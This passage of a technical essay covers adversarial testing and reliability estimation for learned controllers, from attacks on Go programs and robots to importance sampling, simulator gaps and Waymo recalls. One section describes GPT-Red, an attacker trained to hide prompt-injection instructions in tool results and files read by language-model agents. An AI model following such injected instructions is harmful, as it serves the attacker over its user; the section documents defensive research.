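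The nine-round experiment resembles Christiano's scheme, which puts a controller into use only once the adversary has stopped winning. The program never met that standard. It learned to beat each of the first eight attackers in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, so a blue team that checked only those attackers would have seen an almost perfect record. But the last attacker still won, as did a separate attacker that had taken no part in the rounds and used less than 5% as much computing power as the program's training.

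The repairs did make attacks harder. The separate attacker won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits, and the May 2024 version of KataGo lost less often than the original had. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence. Because the vision transformer also failed, the original network design is an unlikely cause of the weakness, but self-play remains a plausible one.

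### How far repairs reach in other controllers

Whether a repair covers a whole class of failures depends partly on who defines the class. A Go player sees all rings as one problem, but the retrained programs appear to have learned something closer to a list of particular rings.

Shi and colleagues found a similar result in their simple walking controller when they deliberately omitted sideways pushes from its training. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes but still fell when a second adversary pushed it to the right, even though the two problems are almost mirror images. After a second round of retraining, it resisted pushes in both directions much better.

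Their repair of the stronger walking controller seems to have gone further. The researchers used the learned adversary in 5% of the controller's practice runs. A newly trained adversary then failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees instead of 3, and the robot followed its speed commands about as accurately as before. This is better evidence that the repair worked than surviving the old attack would be. But each training run of the adversary tends to settle on one strategy, so another attempt might succeed.

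In the game between runner and blocker, retraining the runner cut the original adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. New adversaries won at least as often as the original had, but they had to trip the runner physically because confusing it no longer worked. Gleave and colleagues take this change in tactics as a sign that retraining protected the runner against more than one opponent. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its skill against normal blockers, while one retrained against both kept most of it, though a normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

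*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern outside robotics, in a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks on its weakest point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker then found another weak point, which accounted for most of its successful attacks.

#### Scenes from other searches

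Zhao and colleagues tested whether retraining on scenes from one search helps with scenes from another. They retrained each robot model to imitate its own successful runs in the scenes Q-DEG had found, and set aside a fifth of the scenes from each search for testing. The table gives success rates before and after retraining.

| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 97% → 90% | 96% → 94% | 98% → 96% |
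| Found by random changes | 29% → 49% | 56% → 78% | 77% → 88% |
| Found by a search for failures alone | 28% → 30% | 46% → 76% | 55% → 58% |
| Found by Q-DEG | 55% → 56% | 47% → 69% | 38% → 82% |

The benefit often extended to scenes from the other searches, so the models had learned more than how to handle specific failures. The gains were uneven, however, with π0.5 improving by 44 percentage points on scenes from Q-DEG but by only 3 on scenes from the search for failures alone. All three models became slightly or moderately worse at the original tasks.

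Variety in the training scenes seems to matter. The search that looked only for failures tended to return many similar scenes, and retraining π0-FAST on them lowered its success rate even on other scenes from the same search, from 28% to 25%.

All these test scenes came from searches against the original models. The retrained models failed less often where the original ones had failed, but a new search might find scenes that defeat only the retrained models. In Go, a new attack of this kind exposed the limits of the repair.

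### GPT-Red and agents that read untrusted files

The largest published experiment of this kind concerns language models that act as agents. Such an agent works in a loop similar to that of a controller steering a vehicle. It reads a file, a web page or the output of a software tool, chooses an action, and then reads the result. Anyone who can edit what the agent reads can alter its environment. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's.

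*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. In each run, the attacker may edit one tool result or a small set of ordinary files, but not the user's instructions or other protected material. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these limits. The attacker can test a draft on the agent, observe the response and revise the draft before submitting a final version.

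GPT-Red, the attacker, trained at the same time as several defending models. It earned a reward for a valid, successful attack. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack while still finishing their original task, so they could not earn it by refusing to do anything. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack. With many defenders that had different weaknesses, it had to adapt to each one.

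OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. To test whether the training worked beyond the material it used, the researchers trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also held back whole collections of tasks, and all tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best one. The protection extended to attacks and settings absent from its training, but it was incomplete.

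GPT-5.6 did better when GPT-Red attacked it in scenarios from an earlier public contest. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded against the model without the safeguards that products add. The researchers also found, after correcting one grading error, that it resisted all the attacks people had written for that contest.

This is a harder test than replaying old attacks, because GPT-Red could adjust its drafts to GPT-5.6's responses. It is easier than the test that the repaired Go programs failed, because the attackers that beat those programs had trained against the repaired versions. GPT-Red had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5, and its own attacks had helped to train GPT-5.6. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. GPT-Red also had less practice with images and with attacks spread over several messages, so its failures there would be weaker evidence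 that GPT-5.6 can resist such attacks.

The 4% figure is also an average across scenarios. The attack might succeed about 4% of the time in every scenario, or every time in about 4% of scenarios and never in the rest. An attacker who can choose the scenario would do far better in the second case.

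## Estimating how often a controller will fail

The share of test runs that fail can be very different from the failure rate in use, because the red team chooses how often each situation comes up in its tests. In use, that depends on the weather, the traffic and other people.

Suppose a low sun shines into a delivery robot's camera in 0.1% of its real runs. The controller fails in 20% of those runs and never fails otherwise. A red team that suspects the camera sets up a low sun in half of its tests, so it records failures in 10% of them. The failure rate in real use is 20% of 0.1%, or 0.02%, so the red team's figure is 500 times too high. A red team that didn't think to test a low sun would record no failures, and its figure would be too low.

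### What a series of clean runs shows

Monte Carlo testing measures a failure rate directly, by letting situations arise as often as they do in use and counting the failures. A good controller may not fail at all in such a test. That result limits how high its failure rate can plausibly be, but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

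(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1%, because a controller that fails in 1% of runs on average would complete 300 runs without failing about 5% of the time. The number of runs needed rises quickly as the limit gets stricter.

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time at one run a minute |
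|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

A controller also needs a true failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. If that rate equals the limit, the controller has a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. For a 90% chance, the rate must be about 1/28 of the limit.

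The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If a team does 300 runs on one road in one afternoon, the runs share the same light and weather, so they are not independent. Repeating one run 300 times in a simulator that always gives the same result provides no more evidence than running it once.

It also assumes that situations come up in testing as often as they do in use, so a red team can't apply it to its own clean runs. Even with ordinary runs, a small test may miss the dangerous condition. The delivery robot has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without facing a low sun.

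### Limits on testing very safe systems

Engineers applied this arithmetic to critical software long before learned controllers were common. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

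Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Running 10,000 copies together would still take about 114 years, on average, to produce one failure, and a good estimate of the rate would need several failures.

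Engineers might also try to predict the failure rate from how a program improves as they remove its faults. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because it would so rarely cause a failure.

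Littlewood and Strigini describe the same slowdown in a real command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times that estimated average. The large faults had shown up early, and each later repair brought a smaller improvement.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, it seems the only way to become confident that a repair hasn't done this is to run the repaired software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. So when a blue team retrains a controller, the old version's failure-free runs do not count towards the n in 3/n for the new version.

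*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the best case, in which nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Less serious events are much easier to measure because they are more common. By the same formula, showing that a fleet does no worse than the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles would take about 3.9 million injury-free miles.

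Simulators can reduce the time that testing takes. If 10,000 copies of a controller each ran 100 times faster than real time, they would cover Butler and Finelli's 10 billion hours in just over a year. But the test would measure the failure rate only in the simulated world. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the simulator would have to include every real hazard that causes failures at about that rate, with roughly the right frequency. Few hazards that rare will have appeared in the data engineers use to build simulators.

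### Adding evidence from before the test

The 3/n limit uses only the test runs. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before testing, then updates it with the test results.

In December 2025, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues defended this approach in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list. The researcher argued that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. The researcher added that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation still depends heavily on what came before.

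An estimate of a controller's failure rate can depend heavily on what an engineer assumes before testing. If the engineer thinks the rate is either one in a million or one in 1,000, and that the two are equally likely, then after 3,000 runs without a failure the probability of the lower rate is 95%. The 3/n formula would require three million such runs to support the same claim.

Nearly all of the saving comes from the engineer's assumption that no rate between the two is possible. If one in 10,000 is added as a third possibility and all three start equally likely, 3,000 clean runs raise the probability of the lowest rate to only 56%. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 clean runs.

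The Bayesian calculation helps little when there is almost no prior evidence. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely before testing, the 95% limit after n clean runs is again about 3/n, and the chance that the next n runs will all be clean is only about 50%.

A Bayesian claim is therefore only as strong as the evidence that rules out the intermediate failure rates. That evidence might be a proof about part of the system, or a long record with a very similar system. A developer who bases confidence in a controller on an earlier version also has to say how much retraining could have changed the failure rate. The retrained robot models became worse at their original tasks, which is a reason for caution. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence lets engineers demonstrate a higher level of safety, but not one high enough to meet the strictest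 requirements.

### Importance sampling

A red team can get a failure rate from far fewer runs if it records how much more often than nature it chose each situation. Importance sampling uses this record to correct the count:

1. Write down p(x), the probability that the situation x arises in use.
2. Choose a second distribution, q(x), that makes dangerous situations more common, and draw the test runs from it.
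3. Give each failed run the weight p(x)/q(x), and give each successful run zero.
4. Add up the results and divide by the total number of runs, N.

In symbols, the estimate is

P_fail ≈ (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × (1 if run i fails, 0 if it succeeds)

The delivery robot faces a low sun in 0.1% of real runs and 50% of test runs, so each failure in low sun has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 1,000 test runs, the red team sets up a low sun 500 times and records about 100 failures. Their weights add up to about 0.2, and dividing by the 1,000 test runs gives 0.0002, or 0.02%, the true failure rate.

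With 1,000 runs, this estimate typically has an error of about 9.5%. Ordinary testing would need about 555,000 runs to be as accurate. This method needs far fewer because it only has to test what the controller does when the sun is low. Recordings of ordinary operation can show how often the sun is low, even if another controller or a person was in charge.

That split is not always clean. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conditions that barely depend on the machine, such as the weather, from those that the machine strongly influences. Other drivers may cut in front of a hesitant self-driving car more often than they cut in front of human drivers, in which case recordings of human driving would give the wrong p(x).

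#### What makes the estimate wrong

An error in p(x) causes an error in the estimated failure rate. If the robot actually faces a low sun in 0.5% of runs instead of 0.1%, its true failure rate is 0.1%, but the red team still reports 0.02%. More test runs would reduce the sampling error without correcting this mistake. To account for such errors, He and colleagues would add three allowances to the measured rate: one for sampling error, one for differences between the simulated and real machine, and one for differences between the simulated and real surroundings. The total should be below the acceptable limit. In this case, the allowance for surroundings would have to be at least 0.08%, four times the measured rate.

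The estimate can also be wrong if the sampler never draws some of the conditions that cause failures. It is correct on average only if q(x) is above zero wherever a failure could occur in use. Suppose the robot also fails every time it meets thick fog, which happens in 0.05% of real runs. Its true failure rate is then 0.07%, but if the simulator has no fog, the red team still reports 0.02%.

A sampler that very rarely produces fog is hardly better. If fog appears in one test run in 100,000, a fog failure has a weight of 50. About 99% of 1,000-run tests have no fog, and the red team again reports about 0.02%. In the remaining 1%, one foggy run raises the estimate to about 5%. The average over many such tests is correct, but almost every individual test gives an answer far too low.

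Corso and colleagues recommend looking for unusually large weights as a sign of a poorly chosen q(x). This check would expose the problem only in the 1% of tests that include fog.

If the red team set up a low sun in every run, it would get a more precise estimate of the low-sun failures from the same number of runs, but it would learn nothing about any other condition. The ideal q(x) samples only failures, in proportion to how likely they are, but constructing it requires already knowing where all the failures are.

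#### Reaching rare failures in stages

One way to find a useful q(x) is to approach the failures step by step. In multilevel splitting, also in Corso and colleagues' survey, testers set a series of thresholds leading to failure on a graded score, such as a car's distance from the edge of its lane. They estimate the share of runs that cross the first threshold, start new runs similar to the ones that did, estimate the share of those that cross the second, and so on. The product of these shares is the estimated failure rate. If one run in ten crosses each of six thresholds, the estimate is one in a million. With 1,000 runs at each stage, it takes 6,000 runs and would ideally be off by about 23%. Ordinary testing would need over 18 million runs for that precision.

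The stages have to lead to the failure, though. A car that gradually drifts from the centre passes every threshold before it leaves the lane, but a car that drives perfectly until its network misclassifies a shadow as a bend passes none of them before the error. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that software in general tends to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than because some measurable stress gets too high.

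### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied this problem with controllers for two simulated tasks, driving a racing car and keeping a humanoid robot standing. A run failed if the car hit a wall or the robot fell. Each run gave only a yes-or-no result, with no graded score to guide the search. The median humanoid controller failed once in 110,000 runs.

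A controller fails more often early in its training, so researchers at the AI company DeepMind used records of those early failures to train a second network. This network predicted, from a run's starting conditions, how likely the run was to fail. The researchers used it in two ways.

One way to find a failure is to draw many starting conditions at random, run only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until the controller fails. In the median case, this took 5 runs for the car and 33 for the humanoid, compared with 1,000 and 110,000 for random testing. The method was 198 times faster than random testing for the car and about 3,100 times faster for the humanoid.

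They estimated the failure rate with importance sampling, testing each starting condition in proportion to how often it occurs times the square root of its predicted risk of failure. If two conditions are equally common and one has four times the predicted risk, they tested it twice as often. They proved this rule gives the most precise estimate when the predictions are right.

The researchers needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. That is 14 and 34 times faster, a much smaller gain than in the search for a single failure, because an estimate has to account for all the common kinds of failure while a search can stop at the first one. A tool that finds failures thousands of times faster may therefore be only slightly better at estimating how often they happen.

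The humanoid results also show that a test with no failures can be misleading. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, more than the researchers had used to train the controller. When they compared 50 versions of the controller, 36 had no failures by the end of random testing, so the test could not rank those 36. With the risk predictor, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have picked by random testing.

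Uesato and colleagues say their method relies on the finished controller failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. A simpler method in the same study shows the risk of relying on past failures. It replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, and for one humanoid controller none of them caused a failure any more, although the controller still had other weaknesses. The researchers could confirm their estimates only because simulation took little enough computation to run the controllers millions of times in the ordinary way.

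### Accelerated driving tests

Traffic is harder to sample than starting conditions because other drivers make new choices many times a second. A run's weight is the product of p/q over all those choices. If a tester changes the probabilities by just 1% at each of 1,000 steps, the weight can be anywhere from about 0.00004 to 21,000, and a few runs will dominate the estimate. If the tester makes the same 1% change at only three steps, the weight stays between 0.97 and 1.03.

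Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, therefore changed the traffic only at critical moments. They used recordings of ordinary driving to model how people drive. A trained network decided when a nearby car should make a dangerous move, and with what probability. At all other times, the surrounding cars followed the model of ordinary driving.

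The network was also trained only on the critical moments, which in one experiment removed 99.3% of the steps from the training data. A network trained on all the steps learned nothing useful, because the few informative moments were lost among the rest.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in about one of every 310 accelerated runs of 400 metres. In ordinary simulated traffic, it crashed in about one of every 6.3 million runs. The raw crash rate from the accelerated runs was about 20,000 times too high, but after weighting, it agreed with the ordinary rate within the precision of the test. This is good evidence that the method works in simulation, because the researchers checked it against 234 million ordinary runs.

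The table shows how many runs each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated traffic | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
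| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the last two rows, a real Lincoln with open-source driving software drove on an empty track while a computer added virtual cars around it. These savings are the most impressive and the hardest to verify, because nobody can run 25 million ordinary track tests to see whether they give the same crash rate.

Feng and colleagues tested a variant in which the network learned from the traffic it was producing. The raw crash rate rose steadily during training, which would look like progress to anyone counting only failures, but the weighted estimate was too low. They avoided this underestimate by collecting the training data with a fixed sampling strategy that kept exploring.

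The tests varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road. They did not vary the weather or include damaged signs, so the estimated crash rates omit any crashes these would cause.

### Adaptive stress testing of a commercial truck

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of the failure rate. An adversary, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses a disturbance at each step of a run. In the version that Corso and colleagues describe, its reward at each step is

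- log p(x) for the disturbance it chose, while the run continues
- 0 when the controller fails
- a large penalty, −λ, if the run ends without a failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary gets the most reward by causing a failure through a likely sequence of disturbances. Suppose a car would leave its lane after either three gusts in a row, each with a probability of one in ten, or one violent gust with a probability of one in 10,000. The three gusts score −6.9 in total and the violent gust scores −9.2, so the adversary learns to use the three gusts.

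*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) applies this method to the driving software of Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. In the study, another vehicle cuts in front of a simulated truck on a highway. At each step, the adversary adds an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position, which falsifies the truck's input instead of changing its environment. The statistics work the same way, even though the truck's planner chooses its path by a hierarchy of rules and is not a single learned controller.

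The researchers compared three ways of choosing the errors. Monte Carlo testing drew them at random from an assumed error model. Adaptive stress testing used a trained adversary. Diffusion-based failure sampling trained a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of the error sequences tried so far, generated new ones, and repeated the process.

| Method | Runs in the final test | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
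|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

All three rows describe the same truck in the same manoeuvre, but only the first gives direct evidence about a failure rate. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 clean runs put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.15% of such cut-ins, if position errors occur as the model assumes. The 94.6% and 3.1% measure how well the two searches caused collisions. When the researchers changed only how fast the adversary learned, its collision share ranged from 3% to 96%.

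The two searches also found different failures. The adversary's collisions tended to follow similar patterns. The diffusion-based method caused far fewer collisions, but they were more varied and, under the error model, much more likely. Adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failures, so this result suggests that the adversary found easy collisions instead. The researchers classed four of the diffusion-based method's nine collisions as physically unavoidable and five as failures of the planner.

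Warner and colleagues do not report a weighted failure probability, despite their paper's title. Weighting the adversary's collisions would be risky because the adversary concentrated on a few patterns, and the estimate would leave out any kind of collision the adversary had stopped trying.

The error model is a further difficulty, because the researchers assumed the size of the sensor errors instead of measuring the truck's real sensors. They chose errors that grow with distance and that should be at least as large as those of any sensor meeting its specification. If distances are in metres, the typical error for a vehicle 50 metres ahead is 2 metres. They argue that the truck should be at least as safe with a real sensor within this bound as it was in their simulation.

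That argument works less well for errors that persist. The model treats the error at each step as independent of the last, so a long run of large errors in the same direction is almost impossible under it. Ten in a row, each at least two standard deviations to the left, have a probability of about 4 in 10¹⁷. But a camera that has slipped in its mount might produce the same ten errors every time the truck drives.

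## How test results compare with tracks, streets and accident records

Most of the failure counts and rates described so far come from simulators. How well they apply to a real machine depends on the simulator gap, the difference between what happens in a simulator and in the physical world.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two errors that differences between simulation and reality can cause. A false alarm is a simulated failure that doesn't happen in reality, so engineers spend time on a fault in the simulator. False confidence arises when the simulator is easier than the real world and the controller passes a test that it would fail on the road. The researchers reviewed 235 studies that measure this gap or try to reduce it. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as the realism of the sensor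 data together with the way the vehicle drove. This matters because more realistic images don't by themselves show that simulated and real tests would give the same result.

### Where the gap comes from

A simulator can model the machine itself inaccurately. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) sent the same steering commands to a small robot car and its simulated copy. The real car had an average turning radius of 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right. The simulated car's radius was 0.98 metres in both directions, so it could steer around obstacles that the real car might hit.

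Sensor data are also hard to imitate. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that participants from several companies described lighting and shadows as costly to reproduce, and said that simplified scenes may leave out objects that matter on the road. Simulated people cause a similar problem because they behave only as their model allows. If every simulated pedestrian crosses at a steady pace, repeating the test won't show how the car responds to one who stops halfway.

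A simulator that pauses while the network computes its output also hides the effect of computing delays. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 2.5 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats these delays as a separate source of the gap between simulation and reality. It recommends checking whether the controller that ranks first in simulation still ranks first on the real car.

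### Repeating simulated tests on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports an early comparison of simulation with a full-size car. The car was a Lincoln running Apollo, an open-source driving system with learned perception. In the test scene, it turned right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped out, hesitated and walked on. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. About 2% of the versions failed, meaning that the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

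The researchers then ran seven of the versions on a test track with a dummy pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but with settings close to a failure | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed comfortably | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs that repeated a simulated failure also failed, including one that ended in a collision, and 93% of the runs that repeated a simulated pass also passed. With so few runs, the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 91% for failures and from 68% to almost 100% for passes.

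Even with the 93% figure, simulation could miss many real failures, because nearly all the simulated versions passed. If about 7% of the roughly 1,268 simulated passes would fail on the track, that would be about 85 real failures, compared with about 16 among the simulated failures. The true number is probably lower, because two-thirds of the track runs of simulated passes used settings close to a failure. The researchers would have to test a random sample of the simulated passes on the track to estimate how much lower.

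Track results also vary. In five runs of one version, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Only one version that passed in simulation was unsafe on the track. The car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation, but two other track runs of the same version were safe. Some of this variation may come from the track equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. More runs would help, but eight people needed half a day to set up the test and another half-day for about 25 runs.

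#### Both errors in one small car

The 2025 experiments with the small robot car produced both false alarms and false confidence. The researchers tested a learned controller, based on DAVE-2 and trained on real camera images, and a modular system that detected obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path around them. They also tried mixed reality, in which a real car drives on a real floor while software adds virtual objects to its sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

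| System and course | Simulator | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Learned, hard course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Learned, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

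A tester relying on the simulator would have rejected the learned controller on the hard course, where it never failed in reality, and accepted it in the unfamiliar room, where it always failed.

Differences in sensor data seem to explain most of the mismatch between simulated and real results. When the researchers ran the learned controller on the real car but fed it simulated images, it still failed all five runs on the hard course. When they gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs. The mixed-reality results matched the real ones in every row of the table, but they come from only 29 runs, and the method needs a real car and a track.

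#### Using simulation to choose safe real tests

Some manoeuvres are too dangerous to try on a real car before checking them in simulation. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) studied a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The controller schedules the steering and pedal commands in advance instead of choosing each one as the car moves.

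The controller had succeeded in 90% of trials under its training conditions, but it met the researchers' standard in only 17% of 1,152 simulated trials that varied the weather, the car's initial state and the schedule's switching points. The switching points are part of the controller, so the 17% doesn't measure robustness to environment changes alone.

The researchers used the simulated results to choose safe conditions for trials with a real Mini Cooper. The car's change of heading, sideways slip and rate of turn relative to speed matched the simulation, but the forces and body roll did not. The simulator therefore seems better suited to judging whether the car completes the turn than how close it comes to rolling over. Trials chosen this way can reveal where the simulator wrongly predicts a safe run, but not where it wrongly predicts a failure, because nobody repeats the simulated failures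 with a real car.

### Combining cheap and costly tests

Testers can also use a few real runs to correct the results of many simulated ones. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, do this with a formula that can be written as

estimated danger = R + β(S_many − S_few)

R is the average danger on the real system in a few similar scenes. S_few is the simulator's average for the same scenes, and S_many is its average for many more scenes of that kind. The factor β depends on how closely simulated and real results vary together, and is zero if they are unrelated.

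Suppose R is 0.6, S_few is 0.5 and S_many is 0.7. The lower value of S_few suggests that the few scenes were milder than usual, so with β at 0.5 the estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.7. In the researchers' version, R comes from a model trained on the real tests so far. The method then chooses new real tests from scenes where it predicts failure and that differ from those already tried.

The method found up to twice as many failures as competing methods. In tests on a real four-legged robot, with only 30 trials per search, about a fifth of its trials produced severe failures, while one competing method found none.

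The simulated runs helped much less in a driving task where they were playbacks in which the car's actions did not affect what happened next. In the dangerous regions, the correlation between playback results and those from the more resource-intensive tests was only about 0.15, so β was close to zero.

### Failures on public roads

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's system combines many software components with help from remote staff, so its failures are not always errors by a single learned controller.

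#### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. It then drove around the bus, close to children who were getting off.

Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The 100 million miles were driven with earlier versions of the software, so they were weak evidence about how the old feature would work with the new predictions.

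Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November "following successful validation", but the recall report does not describe that validation. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars without the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November.

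In early December, Waymo tested two cars with seven of the district's buses, made by different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). The next documented failure had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A test of the driving software alone would miss this failure unless it included wrong answers from remote staff.

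The matter was still open in November 2026, when NHTSA began a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding and that the total count is not public. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March.

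Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it made them less frequent, because the period after it was much longer. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 20 in the year after it, two-thirds would have come afterwards, but the monthly number would have fallen from five to fewer than two. Even at that rate, the cars would still have been breaking a rule that allows no exceptions.

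#### Construction zones and floods

Waymo's construction-zone recall shows that a repair for one kind of road closure can leave cars failing at another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until a repair that month improved the cars' response to closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June.

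Five of the April events happened on one day, and all seven May events happened on another. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake in the same kind of scene, so their miles are not fully independent. The 3/n formula would therefore make a fleet's clean record look stronger than it is.

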